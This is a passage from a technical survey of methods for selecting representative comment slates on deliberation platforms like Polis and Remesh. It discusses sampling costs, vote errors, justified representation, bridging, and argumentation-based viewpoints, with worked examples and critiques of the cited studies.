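With 500 comments, a slate of five, $\delta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.176 and $\ell$ is 746. Asking 746 people about each of 500 comments in each of five rounds takes about 1.9 million answers.

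| Plan | Answers with 1,000 participants | Answers with 10,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes on every comment | 500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Greedy sampling by the formula | about 1,900,000 | about 1,900,000 |
| Everyone votes on 20 comments | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Sampling therefore reduces the work in the larger consultation but adds to it in the smaller one. The true total is somewhat higher because people must also vote on the comments already chosen. If each person votes on 20 comments at a time, the paper's full formula gives a total of up to 2.46 million votes, or 246 from each of 10,000 participants. In Gelauff's data, participants in the median consultation cast 32.5 votes each.

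Even these figures look too low for the guarantee. With 746 people, the formula ensures only that each estimate is within about 9 percentage points of the truth. A round could then choose a comment whose reach is 17 percentage points below that of the best one, and this could happen in each of the five rounds. The proof appears to treat an error measured as a share of participants as if it were a number of people. Repeating the calculation with shares throughout gives about 58,000 people per comment per round, even if the best slate covers everyone. The number of answers would still grow only slightly faster than $m$ as long as the best slate covers a sizeable share of people, but in a consultation of 10,000, asking everyone about every comment would take fewer answers.

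The paper's example, with 1,000 comments and eight places, contains a separate error. It gives 432,920 answers, but the formula yields 4.33 million. By that formula, sampling needs fewer answers than asking every participant about every comment once there are more than about 4,300 participants, not 433.

The sampling methods performed much better in experiments than any of these numbers suggest. Lindeboom and colleagues ran them on their 18 Polis datasets and on 100 artificial ones, choosing eight comments each time. The slates covered around 80% of participants when votes were complete, and reached 85–95% of that coverage with about 20 answers per participant.

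They also tested a local search that can meet quotas, such as a minimum number of comments from each region. With quotas, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach only half of the best possible coverage. Local search keeps the guarantee close to 63%, but in theory it needs far more answers from participants. On average across the 18 Polis datasets, it reached about 95% of the score it gets with complete votes, using roughly 100 answers per participant. The proof would require each participant to answer about 700 million sets of 20 comments to guarantee a comparable result on the Uber data alone.

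For these tests, Lindeboom and colleagues counted every missing vote as a disapproval and removed comments that more than half of the participants approved. Treating missing votes this way gives the lowest possible coverage, so the absolute scores are pessimistic, but the comparison between partial and complete votes is not necessarily pessimistic.

### Asking for something other than votes on comments

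If opinions have a known structure, a platform can ask far fewer questions. In *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information*, Springham, Elkind and colleagues (2025) assume that all comments lie on a line, such as from left to right, and that each person approves one unbroken stretch of it. The platform can then ask whether a person's approvals all lie between two given comments, and use each answer to narrow down the stretch. The expected number of questions per person depends on the size of the slate and the number of political camps, but not on the number of comments. The resulting slates meet a standard called PJR+, which requires that if $\ell n/k$ people all approve some comment missing from the slate, they between them approve at least $\ell$ comments on it.

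The assumption is strong because the platform needs the order of the comments and the rough distribution of opinions along the line. Even the two-dimensional Polis map captured less than half of the variation in the Uber votes.

Frank Connor's *Learning Proportional Committees from Violation Feedback* (2026) proposes collecting objections to whole slates. The platform publishes a slate, and any group that is large enough and poorly represented can name a missing comment that all its members approve. The platform keeps every comment named this way and fills the other places as it likes. Connor proves that the platform withdraws at most $k$ slates before one meets PJR+, however many participants and comments there are.

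The argument is simplest for plain justified representation. An objecting group has at least $n/k$ members, none of whom approves any comment on the slate. Once the platform adds a comment they all approve and keeps it, none of them can belong to a later objecting group. The groups therefore never overlap, so there can be at most $k$ of them.

A slate of five would thus need at most five revisions. The proof assumes, though, that some group will raise a valid objection whenever one exists and that no group will raise a false one. To object, scattered people who share a favourite comment would first have to find each other. An auditor with complete ballots could find them, but the method is meant to avoid collecting complete ballots.

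### Mistaken answers

Participants misread comments, click the wrong button and get tired. Lindeboom and colleagues model the resulting errors by reversing each answer independently with a fixed probability below one half. The platform can ask every participant about every comment several times and use the majority of each person's answers to each comment. This takes on the order of $nm$ answers, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can guarantee the full 63% with fewer, because which slates are good enough may depend on a few approvals that could be anywhere in the table.

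For the Uber data, with 1,921 participants, 197 comments and one answer in ten wrong, the proof requires asking each question 32 times, or about 6,300 answers per person. No participant would tolerate this, and it would probably not work anyway, because someone who misunderstands a comment will tend to repeat the same error. Repetition would also not remove the errors introduced when Polis automatically records authors as agreeing with their own comments.

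Simulations again give a milder picture. Coverage, relative to what the same methods achieve with complete and correct votes, was roughly as follows.

| Answers per participant | All answers correct | 10% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 85–95% | 70–80% |
| About 100 | about 95% | 85–95% |
| Every comment | 100% | 95–97% |

Errors do little harm when people vote on every comment, but much more when votes are scarce. With complete votes, about 80% of participants had a chosen comment they approved of, so the worst combination of errors and missing votes would leave perhaps four in ten without one.

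### How far one vote can move the result

Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, study how much a slate can change when one participant adds, withdraws or moves one approval. At most one item changes under approval voting, but the whole slate can change under harmonic scoring, coverage or the greedy version of either.

To illustrate their construction, suppose that a slate has three places and there are six comments, $a_1,a_2,a_3$ and $b_1,b_2,b_3$. Nine participants each approve one $a$ and one $b$, with every combination occurring once. A tenth approves nothing. The slate of three $a$ comments and the slate of three $b$ comments tie for best, because each gives all nine participants exactly one comment they approve. A mixture of $a$ and $b$ comments does worse, because it gives some participants two and others none. If the tenth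 participant now approves $a_1$, the three $a$ comments become the only best slate, and a platform that had published the $b$ comments would have to replace all of them.

Representation hardly changes in this example, since nine of the ten people had one approved item on the slate before and all ten have one afterwards. The change matters little if the slate only serves to start the next discussion. But the slate is harder to defend as a report on public opinion if one click can replace its entire content.

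The result describes a worst case that relies on an exact tie, and doesn't show how often real consultations come close to one. Checking a particular consultation can also be hard. For approval voting, a computer can quickly find the smallest number of changed approvals that would alter the outcome, but Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for the other rules mentioned here. A platform could still get a rough answer by repeatedly changing a few votes at random and rerunning the rule, then publish how often each comment keeps its place.

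Approval voting is stable because it scores each comment separately, but this can also shut out a large minority. A platform should therefore not choose it for stability alone.

### When discussion changes many votes

Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so a slate based on early votes can be out of date by the time the discussion ends. Mehra, Sreenivas and Larson (2023), in *Deliberation and Voting in Approval-Based Multi-Winner Elections*, simulated what happens if people talk first and vote afterwards. Each simulated election had 80 voters in a majority and 20 in a minority, who chose five of 50 candidates. In a discussion, voters took turns to report how much they valued each candidate. A listener $i$ who valued candidate $c$ at $u_i(c)$ and heard speaker $x$ report $u_x(c)$ moved to

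$$(1-w)\,u_i(c)+w\,u_x(c)$$

if the two values were close enough, and otherwise did not move. The weight $w$ was usually larger when both belonged to the same camp.

Mehra and colleagues scored each result by multiplying its total satisfaction by its coverage, each expressed as a ratio to the best possible slate. Without discussion, approval voting scored 0.838 and Proportional Approval Voting 0.920. Approval voting scored 0.953 after one round of discussion in mixed groups and 0.984 after five rounds with changing groups. Discussion among like-minded people raised the score only to 0.880.

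Mehra and colleagues conclude that simple rules can do as well as complex ones if discussion is well organised. These figures suggest only that good discussion can matter more than the choice of rule, because they compare approval voting after discussion with Proportional Approval Voting before it. The model also makes agreement likely, because listeners can move towards a speaker but never away, and when everyone approves similar candidates, most rules will choose similar slates.

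These elections were also easy for approval voting, which satisfied extended justified representation in 99.5% of them before participants had talked. On the Polis data that Halpern and colleagues used, approval voting often fell below the certifying level.

The simulation also tracked how many of the minority's original favourites were chosen. A proportional slate would contain one. Approval voting chose none before discussion, 0.48 on average after one round in mixed groups, and 0.66 after five rounds. So discussion won some support for the minority's candidates, but part of the improvement in the scores came from minority voters adopting majority views. A platform that counts only the final votes cannot distinguish these two effects.

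Real platforms can measure such shifts by asking people to vote twice. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* describes a vTaiwan consultation on AI regulation in December 2024. In it, 104 people voted online and 44 people later attended a workshop in Taipei, where participants discussed the same statements and voted on them again. The organisers measured the change in each statement's average score. But if ten people switch from agreeing to disagreeing and ten others switch the opposite way, the average stays the same, even though 20 votes have changed and a different slate may now be the fair one.

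### When the votes are not a random sample

The sampling guarantees for both proportionality and coverage assume that the platform draws people at random and that they answer whatever it shows them. In practice, participants decide when to arrive, what to skip and when to leave. Lindeboom and colleagues found that in Polis data, often up to a third of participants respond to only one comment, frequently their own, while a few vote on hundreds. They doubt that the recorded votes represent how people would have voted on all the comments.

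Collecting more votes does not fix this problem. Suppose that 30% of participants support a comment, and that 60% of those supporters vote on it, compared with 20% of everyone else. Approvals will then make up about 56% of its votes. With a hundred times as many participants and the same response rates, the estimate of support would be more precise, but it would still be about 56% instead of 30%.

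Timing also matters, especially for an adaptive method. In the largest consultation in Gelauff's collection, run by the German left-wing movement Aufstehen with more than 33,000 participants, 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours. Early participants may differ from later ones, yet their votes shape the provisional slate and determine which comments everyone else sees. A platform has a record of how likely it was to show each comment, so it can correct for its own choices by giving more weight to votes on comments it rarely showed. It has no such record of why people left or skipped a comment, so it can't correct for those choices in the same way.

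Gelauff found that 29.4% of votes on the organisers' opening comments were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on comments by participants. Participants may influence one another, writing more agreeable comments because they have just read many that others agreed with. The way Polis chooses which comments to show could also explain part of the difference.

If people can see earlier results before they vote, they may follow those results or react against them. *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization* (2008) reports that reviewers on sites such as Amazon and IMDB tended to contradict the ratings already posted, which softened the overall opinion. The paper suggests that herding may occur on some other sites because voting there takes no effort. Voting on Polis takes almost no effort either, so the Amazon result may not apply to it. Whether people follow earlier results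 or react against them, a thousand votes contain less independent information than the formulas assume.

Hiding all results until voting closes would limit this influence, but it would also remove the feedback that prompts new ideas. As a compromise, the organiser could ask a randomly chosen group of participants to vote on a random set of comments before they see any results, then use their votes to check the slate that the full consultation produces. Some of this group would still decline or leave early, so the organiser would need to report how many.

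## Selection rules compared on Remesh dialogues

Remesh, a platform that governments, companies and non-profits use for group dialogues, predicts every vote that participants did not cast. This lets researchers run any selection rule on its data as if everyone had voted on everything. Grossi notes that almost all work on representative slates is academic, and platforms seldom publish comparisons of their own. Two research teams have used Remesh data to check which participants different slates would have left out.

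### How Remesh collects and predicts votes

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how a moderator leads the dialogue by sending messages, polls and open questions. After an open question, each participant writes an answer, says whether they agree with some of the other answers, and chooses one answer from each of several pairs. In a live dialogue this takes a few minutes. Participants then see what share of the group agreed with their answer, and the moderator can use the results to decide what to ask next.

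Nearly everyone answers, so a question put to 300 people produces about 300 comments, and nobody can vote on more than a small fraction of them in a few minutes. A model predicts the rest. In an early version, Bilich, Masood and colleagues (2023), in *Faster Peace via Inclusivity*, give participant $i$ a value $u_{ic}$ for each comment $c$ and set

$$\Pr(i \text{ agrees with } c)=\sigma(u_{ic}+b_i),\qquad \Pr(i \text{ prefers } c \text{ to } c')=\sigma(u_{ic}-u_{ic'}).$$

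Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and $b_i$ measures how readily the participant agrees with comments in general. Many sets of values would fit the few votes available, so the model favours those that a small number of underlying patterns can explain. If two people have voted alike, one person's vote on a new comment helps to predict the other's.

Bilich and colleagues tested the model on about 110 online crowdworkers. Its accuracy in predicting hidden votes levelled off at 70–80% once each person had supplied about 15 votes and comparisons. The estimated error in the share of the group that agreed with a comment was much smaller, about 1.5 percentage points, because individual errors in opposite directions can cancel out. That is good enough for a rule that needs only approval rates, but individual errors matter more for justified representation, which depends on which people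 approve the same comment.

*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents a later model that adds an LLM so that predictions can draw on other dialogues, including ones in other languages. With this model, the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as participants and comments increase.

### Dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

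From April to July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used Remesh to look for common ground among peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. They ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organisations, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). They first held separate dialogues with Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, with around 100 people in all. They then held a joint dialogue with about 120 people.

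The separate dialogues were meant to build trust. Participants listed what they would not accept from the other side and what they would not do themselves, and the lists partly matched. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

In each dialogue, participants used Remesh to answer questions and vote. The organisers then used the completed vote matrix to shortlist comments. GPT-4 models condensed the shortlist into a few clear statements, which native speakers checked against the original comments. Representatives of both sides reviewed the statements before the participants voted on them.

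The shortlist combined two forms of bridging. One ranked each comment by its lowest approval rate in any demographic group. With many groups, a single wrong prediction about one of them can rule out a good comment, so the organisers also used the model behind Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that adds user-written context to posts. It approximates participant $i$'s vote on comment $c$ as

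$$\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_c+f_i f_c.$$

The numbers $f_i$ and $f_c$ place participants and comments along the main line of disagreement, so their product accounts for support that comes from a participant and a comment being on the same side. The number $\beta_c$ measures the remaining support, and a high value suggests that a comment appeals to both sides.

Participants voted on every statement in the final vote, so the results include no predicted votes. Five demands to world leaders won at least 90% agreement in each of the three groups, and participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Agreement with five messages to people in the region ranged from 84%, for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion, to 96%, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

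The final vote is the best feature of this design because it shows that the agreement was not an artefact of the prediction model or the LLM. However, it cannot show which good comments the shortlist missed. The participants were also self-selected peacebuilders, so the results are weak evidence about Israelis and Palestinians in general. There was no control group, so it is unclear whether a simpler process would have done as well. Konya and colleagues warn that bridging tends to favour vague statements because they are easier to agree on. The call to condemn violence and promote human dignity may be an example, but the demand to end the occupation is hardly vague.

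### What justified representation costs

Bridging can select comments that most people don't approve of. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025), by Manon Revel and colleagues at Meta, gives an example with two groups of six people and three comments to select. Each group has a comment that is popular among its own members but has no support in the other group. One person from each group approves of three other comments, which nobody else likes. Bridging picks those three because they have the highest minimum approval rate in either group, one in six, and this leaves ten of the twelve people unrepresented.

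Revel and colleagues therefore keep whatever score a platform already uses and require the slate to satisfy justified representation as well. They measure what this costs by the ratio

$$\text{price}=\frac{\text{highest total score of any slate}}{\text{highest total score of a slate with justified representation}}.$$

A price of 1 means that the requirement does not lower the total score. In the worst case, the price is $k$ for bridging and unbounded for a score based only on the comments' text. It is much lower if participants fall into a few groups and each group has a comment that all its members approve. With $\gamma$ such groups, one comment per group is enough to represent everybody, and the platform can fill the other $k-\gamma$ places with its highest-scoring comments. The price is then at most $k/(k-\gamma)$, or 1.33 for two groups and eight places.

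Revel and colleagues compared selection rules on ten questions about campus protests from Remesh dialogues held in 2024, choosing eight comments for each question. They compared three scores: total approvals, which they call engagement; the lowest approval rate among left-, centre- and right-leaning participants; and the average rating for seven text qualities, such as respect and reasoning, from Perspective API, Google Jigsaw's comment-rating tool. Participants count as unrepresented if they approve none of the eight chosen comments.

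| Score | Average price | Unrepresented without the requirement | Unrepresented with it | Questions where the slate already passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 1.05 | 18% | 5% | 3 of 10 |
| Lowest group approval | 1.06 | 15% | 4% | 5 of 10 |
| Text qualities | 1.18 | about 5% | 2% | 10 of 10 |

A price of 1.05 means that the slate loses about 5% of its approvals, which is a small loss for reducing the unrepresented share from 18% to 5%. The price does not measure changes in clicks, replies or time spent on a site.

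The true price of requiring justified representation is even lower. The requirement doesn't reduce the score when the highest-scoring slate already satisfies it, which was the case for the text score on all ten questions. That score's measured price of 1.18 therefore comes entirely from the greedy shortcut that Revel and colleagues used to build the slates. The shortcut starts with comments that reach many unrepresented people, regardless of how those comments score.

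The shortcut also explains part of the benefit. On one question, 23% of participants approved no comment on the bridging slate. The slate still satisfied justified representation, because no single comment was approved by enough of these participants to make up an eighth of all participants. The greedy slate left only 2% without a comment they approved. A platform that only checked whether its existing slate satisfied justified representation would have missed this improvement.

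The requirement restricts the selection very little. Two comments were enough to satisfy it on nine of the ten questions, and one was enough on the tenth, so at least six of the eight places remained free.

### Sharing the places evenly

Suppose that a slate has six places for twelve participants, so that two people are enough to claim a place. Eight participants approve $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ and $a_4$, and the other four approve $b_1$ and $b_2$. Nobody approves $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ or $z_4$. The slate

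$$\{a_1,b_1,z_1,z_2,z_3,z_4\}$$

satisfies justified representation, since everyone approves either $a_1$ or $b_1$. The platform could fill the other four places with anything.

Balanced justified representation, which comes from work on statements written by LLMs, closes this gap by giving every item on the slate an equal share of the participants. A slate $W$ satisfies it if the platform can assign each participant $i$ to an item $\omega(i)$, with either $\lfloor n/k\rfloor$ or $\lceil n/k\rceil$ participants per item, so that there is no group $G$ with

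$$|G|\ge\frac nk,\qquad \bigcap_{i\in G}A_i\neq\emptyset,\qquad \omega(i)\notin A_i\ \text{ for every } i\in G.$$

A slate fails if a group large enough to claim a place on it has a comment that all its members approve, but none of them approves the item they are assigned. Any slate that passes also satisfies justified representation, because a person who approves nothing on the slate cannot approve their assigned item.

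In the example, only two people can be assigned to each of $a_1$ and $b_1$. The other eight must be assigned to comments that nobody approves, and at least six of these eight approve $a_2$, so the slate fails. The slate $\{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4,b_1,b_2\}$ passes, with two supporters assigned to each comment.

A balanced slate does not always exist if each comment can appear only once. If all twelve people approved only $a_1$, two could be assigned to it, and the other ten would have a valid complaint. Balancing the slate would require listing $a_1$ six times, which would make it proportional but useless as a summary.

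### Near-identical comments

Redundancy is a practical problem on Remesh because participants answer the same question separately, and many write much the same thing. If most people hold one view and eight of them phrase it well, the eight comments with the most approvals may all express that view. Voting theorists call such copies clones, and some voting rules are designed to resist them. Balanced justified representation does not prevent redundancy. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are four wordings of one idea, three of the places on the balanced slate are redundant.

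Hafid and colleagues propose DiverseBJR, a rule meant to keep the balance and avoid the repetition. It compares comments by their votes, not their text. The distance between two comments is the share of participants who approve one but not the other, and two comments are neighbours if this distance is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$. The goal is a balanced slate in which replacing any comment with one that has no neighbours among the slate's other comments would break the balance.

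They do not prove that such a slate exists whenever a balanced one does, and under their exact definition it sometimes does not. Suppose a slate has one place and there are two candidate comments, each approved by a different half of the participants. Either comment alone makes a balanced slate, but each can be swapped for the other, so neither slate qualifies. The definition presumably should forbid only swaps that remove a near-copy. Their formula for balanced justified representation has a similar slip. It requires someone in each group to be assigned the exact comment the group shares, so the balanced slate in the earlier example would fail, because the two people assigned to $a_1$ also share $a_2$. The algorithms they tested do not impose either condition literally.

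The DiverseBJR algorithm fills one place at a time:

1. It looks for the comment with the most approvals among participants who have not yet been assigned. If enough of them approve it to fill a place, the comment joins the slate. In a tie, the algorithm prefers comments with fewer neighbours.
2. It assigns the required number of supporters to that comment, starting with those who approve the fewest other remaining comments.
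3. It excludes the new comment's neighbours from any places that will later be filled at random, but only if a quick simulation finds a way to fill the remaining places fairly without them.
4. When no comment has enough unassigned supporters, it picks one at random from those it has not excluded.

Diversity therefore affects only ties and random choices. A near-copy with one more supporter than its rivals still gets on the slate.

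Similar votes are also an imperfect sign of similar meaning. The same people can support both free speech on campus and a ban on masks at protests, and a summary would lose something by dropping either. The threshold makes this worse, because Hafid and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.8, so two comments are neighbours even if 80% of participants vote differently on them. Two comments with 60% approval each can never be further apart than that, however different their supporters are. At this setting, the rule favours comments with opposing supporters, which is quite different from removing duplicates. Higher thresholds gave better results in their tests, and DiverseBJR outperformed the plain balanced rule at every value they tried.

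### Which rule did best

Hafid and colleagues compared the rules on six of the ten questions Revel and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent. They called a question consensual if five randomly chosen comments left fewer than 5% of participants unrepresented, and controversial if they left more than 20% unrepresented.

| Question, shortened | Type | Participants | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
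| How has experience with protests influenced your view of the right to assemble? | Controversial | 105 | 105 |
| What makes a protest appropriate? | Controversial | 307 | 306 |
| What makes a protest inappropriate? | Consensual | 306 | 299 |
| Why have you not attended a protest? | Consensual | 201 | 201 |
| How could inappropriate protests be limited? | Consensual | 303 | 299 |
| How could appropriate protests be protected? | Consensual | 305 | 302 |

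"Controversial" here means only that a typical answer appeals to few people. The question about personal experience may count as controversial because it is hard to agree with someone else's experience.

Remesh's predictions are probabilities, and Hafid and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as approval and the rest as disapproval. They ran seven rules for choosing comments. One picked comments at random as a benchmark, and another picked those with the most approvals. Bridging ranked comments by their lowest approval rate among political groups, which ranged from very liberal to very conservative. A diversity rule chose comments to cover the range of voting patterns. The last three were greedy versions of justified representation, balanced justified representation and DiverseBJR. They also tried having ChatGPT choose the comments, but this failed because it sometimes returned too few.

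They used five measures:

- the share of participants who approve nothing on the slate;
- the same share within each political group, taking the median group;
- consensus, meaning the highest value that any comment on the slate reaches for its lowest approval rate in a political group;
- the coverage gap, which is the distance from the slate to the least similar comment left off it, or $\max_{c\notin W}\min_{w\in W}d(c,w)$;
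- redundancy, the share of the slate that repeats other items, so that a slate of five with three linked neighbours scores 2/5.

The median is a weak test of fairness between political groups. With five groups, two could be left out completely without changing it.

The paper reports most results as graphs. On the two controversial questions, they show the following pattern.

| Measure | Best result | Other rules |
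|---|---|---|
| Unrepresented participants | DiverseBJR, typically, with two or three comments | Most approvals did no better than random; bridging was in between |
| Unrepresented in the median group | DiverseBJR, typically, with two or three comments | Similar to the overall result |
| Consensus | Bridging | DiverseBJR was close to most approvals from two comments upwards |
| Coverage gap | Diversity, at most sizes | Most approvals was usually worst |
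| Redundancy | Diversity | DiverseBJR came second on small slates |

The results for bridging and diversity are unsurprising because these rules were built to do well on those measures. The more informative result is that choosing comments by simple approval counts left out at least as many people as choosing them at random, probably because the most popular comments had largely the same supporters.

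The representation rules lost their advantage as slates grew. On moderately large slates, the diversity rule sometimes represented more people than justified representation or its balanced version. This is partly because Hafid and colleagues' rule for justified representation filled the remaining places at random once it had satisfied the requirement. Revel and colleagues needed at most two comments to satisfy the requirement on a slate of eight, so on larger slates the rule was probably choosing most comments at random. Filling those places by approvals or coverage would have made the comparison fairer.

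On the consensual questions, all the rules represented more people, and the differences between them mattered less. Redundancy rose quickly because many comments had wide support. On medium and large slates, the balanced rules generally had a larger coverage gap than bridging did.

Hafid and colleagues conclude that DiverseBJR offers the best compromise for slates of about one to five comments. The evidence is rather thin because it comes mainly from two questions, one of which had 105 participants. A platform that reports ten or twenty comments has little reason to prefer DiverseBJR.

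### A check with complete votes

Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on data from a British study to see whether the results depended on predicted votes. Around 200 participants had discussed nine policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in small groups, and each person rated the opinions of everyone else in their group on a seven-point scale. Hafid and colleagues counted the three levels of agreement as approval and kept the 174 groups with exactly five members. They could not test bridging or measure consensus, because the public data does not include political leanings.

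The representation rules again reduced the number of unrepresented people quickly, and the balanced rules had smaller coverage gaps and less redundancy than approval counts. The exception was when there was only one place, where picking the most approved opinion left out the fewest people. This is true by definition, since the most approved opinion represents the most people, although Hafid and colleagues call it unexpected. With one place, justified representation protects only a unanimous group, so their rule picks at random when no such group exists.

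This check makes it less likely that the findings are a product of Remesh's model. But it does not test the rules at the scale where platforms need them, because people in a group of five can read all five opinions.

### Predicted votes and political labels

Turning predicted probabilities into yes-or-no votes can create agreement that does not exist. If each of 100 people has a 60% chance of approving a comment, about 60 of them would approve it, but a threshold of 0.5 records 100 approvals. If the chance is 40%, it records none. Groups that share a comment can therefore look larger and more united than they are, which may be one reason one or two comments could satisfy justified representation. This could be tested by drawing each vote at random according to its predicted probability, repeating this many times, and counting how often each rule's slate still meets the criterion.

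Revel and colleagues were surprised that the text score, which uses no votes, represented more people than bridging did. They suggest that the seven qualities may appeal to a wider range of groups. They also suggest that the prediction model may assign higher agreement to longer comments, which Perspective API tends to score higher.

Both comparisons reuse old dialogues, so they cannot show how people would respond to a different slate. For example, a minority that sees its view on the screen may stay longer or argue harder. For this reason, Revel and colleagues call for randomised tests on real platforms.

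The version of bridging used in these comparisons has another practical drawback, because it requires a political label for each participant. People may not want to reveal their politics, and sorting a small dialogue by label produces very small groups. With 105 participants in five groups, the average group has 21 members, so one vote changes its approval rate by almost five percentage points. Justified representation needs no labels, and in Revel and colleagues' tests it still improved representation on the left, in the centre and on the right on all ten questions when the score was total approvals or bridging. Bridging can also work without labels. Polis and Community Notes infer the divisions from votes, and a platform without reliable political data could do the same.

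## Choosing consistent viewpoints from a Canadian discussion of electoral reform

The selection rules so far ignore what the comments mean. A slate can satisfy justified representation and still contain two comments that contradict each other, and it does not show which comments belong together. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes selecting a few viewpoints instead of a few comments. Each viewpoint is a set of comments that one person could consistently hold and defend against objections. The paper's model, the approval-based social argumentation framework, needs participants' approvals and a list of which comments are objections to which others.

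### From eight comments to eight viewpoints

The example uses eight comments from a Canadian discussion of electoral reform, published by the Computational Democracy Project. Under first-past-the-post, Canada's current system, the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. Proportional representation (PR) gives parties seats in line with their votes. Two ways of doing this are the single transferable vote (STV), in which people rank candidates, and the mixed-member proportional system (MMP), which combines district seats with party seats.

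| Comment | Content | Approvals from 187 participants |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | PR divides opinion so much that nothing gets done | 11 |
| $f_2$ | First-past-the-post gives more stable governance | 40 |
| $p_1$ | A party's share of seats should match its share of votes | 111 |
| $p_2$ | PR will reduce partisanship and promote cooperation | 88 |
| $p_3$ | PR will reduce policy swings and make policies last | 89 |
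| $s_1$ | STV, unlike MMP, does not write parties into the system | 9 |
| $s_2$ | Naming a favourite candidate and some alternatives is simple | 8 |
| $m_1$ | MMP is simpler than STV, so the public is more likely to support it | 6 |

Bernreiter and colleagues added the attacks by hand. An attack from one comment to another means the first counts against the second, so nobody can accept both. In their graph, $f_1$ attacks $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $p_2$ attacks $f_1$. $f_2$ and $p_3$ attack each other, and $m_1$ conflicts with $s_1$ and $s_2$.

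The rest follows from abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It is abstract because it ignores what the arguments are about and uses only the attacks between them. A set of comments is

- conflict-free if no comment in it attacks another comment in it;
- admissible if it is conflict-free and answers every attack, meaning that whenever an outside comment attacks a member, some member attacks that comment;
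- a preferred extension, or viewpoint, if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

The set $\{p_1\}$ is conflict-free but not admissible, because it contains no comment that answers $f_1$. Comment $p_2$ does answer $f_1$, so $\{p_1,p_2\}$ is admissible. It is still not a viewpoint, because more comments can be added while keeping it admissible.

The graph contains three separate disputes, and a viewpoint takes one side in each. It contains either $f_1$ or both $p_1$ and $p_2$, either $f_2$ or $p_3$, and either $m_1$ or both $s_1$ and $s_2$. This gives $2\times2\times2=8$ viewpoints, including

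$$\{p_1,p_2,p_3,s_1,s_2\},\quad \{f_2,p_1,p_2,m_1\},\quad \{f_1,f_2,m_1\},\quad \{f_1,p_3,s_1,s_2\}.$$

The last of these is consistent, but hardly anyone seems to hold it. Only two participants approved both $f_1$ and $p_3$, and each also approved something that conflicts with $f_1$ or $p_3$. The platform therefore needs votes to find out which consistent viewpoints people hold.

### Matching participants to viewpoints

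Participants' actual approvals do not always match a viewpoint. Of the 187 participants, 21 approved at least one conflicting pair, including seven who approved $f_2$, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, in which $f_2$ and $p_3$ conflict. The most common choice, made by 33 people, was $p_1$ alone, which is not admissible.

Bernreiter and colleagues assume that a participant who had enough time to consider all the comments would reach a consistent and defensible viewpoint. They treat the recorded approvals as an incomplete and possibly inconsistent sign of what that viewpoint would be. If $A_i$ is the set of comments that participant $i$ approves, the representation score of a viewpoint $V$ is the share of those approvals that it contains:

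$$\text{rep}_i(V)=\frac{|V\cap A_i|}{|A_i|}.$$

When the platform publishes several viewpoints, each participant's score comes from the viewpoint that fits them best. For example, someone who approves $f_2$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ scores $1/3$ with $\{f_1,f_2,m_1\}$ and 1 with $\{f_2,p_1,p_2,m_1\}$, so their score is 1, which means that the second viewpoint fully represents them.

The seven people who approved $f_2$ and all three $p$ comments can never score more than $3/4$, because no viewpoint contains both $f_2$ and $p_3$. Core-representation corrects for this by dividing by the best number that any viewpoint could achieve:

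$$\text{rep}^c_i(V)=\frac{|V\cap A_i|}{\max_{V'}|V'\cap A_i|}.$$

These seven now score 1 with any viewpoint that contains three of their four comments. If no viewpoint contains anything a participant approves, that participant's core score is 1 by definition. A large enough published set can always give everybody a core score of 1, since the platform can include each person's best viewpoint, but it may be impossible to give everybody an ordinary score of 1.

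### Four rules for choosing viewpoints

Publishing all eight viewpoints would be a poor summary, so the platform has to choose $k$ of them. Bernreiter and colleagues compare four rules:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of participants' scores.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest score.
- The harmonic rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest, $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, and maximises $s_1+\tfrac12 s_2+\dots+\tfrac1n s_n$.
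- Maximum coverage maximises the number of participants who score 1.

The harmonic rule applies the weights of harmonic scoring to people instead of items, so it gives less weight to people who are already better represented than others.

A small example from the paper separates the rules. Four participants need one viewpoint from three.

| Viewpoint | Participants' scores | Sum | Lowest | Harmonic total | Fully represented |
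|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $V_1$ | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.08 | 3 |
| $V_2$ | 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.23 | 2 |
| $V_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule and maximum coverage choose $V_1$, the harmonic rule chooses $V_2$ and the egalitarian rule chooses $V_3$. Each rule also has a greedy version, which adds one viewpoint at a time.

On the Canadian data, with two viewpoints to choose, the rules split into two camps.

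| Chosen pair | Rules that choose it | Average score | Lowest score | Average core score | Fully represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p_1,p_2,p_3,s_1,s_2\}$ and $\{f_2,p_1,p_2,m_1\}$ | Utilitarian, maximum coverage | 0.9378 | 0 | 0.9706 | 159 |
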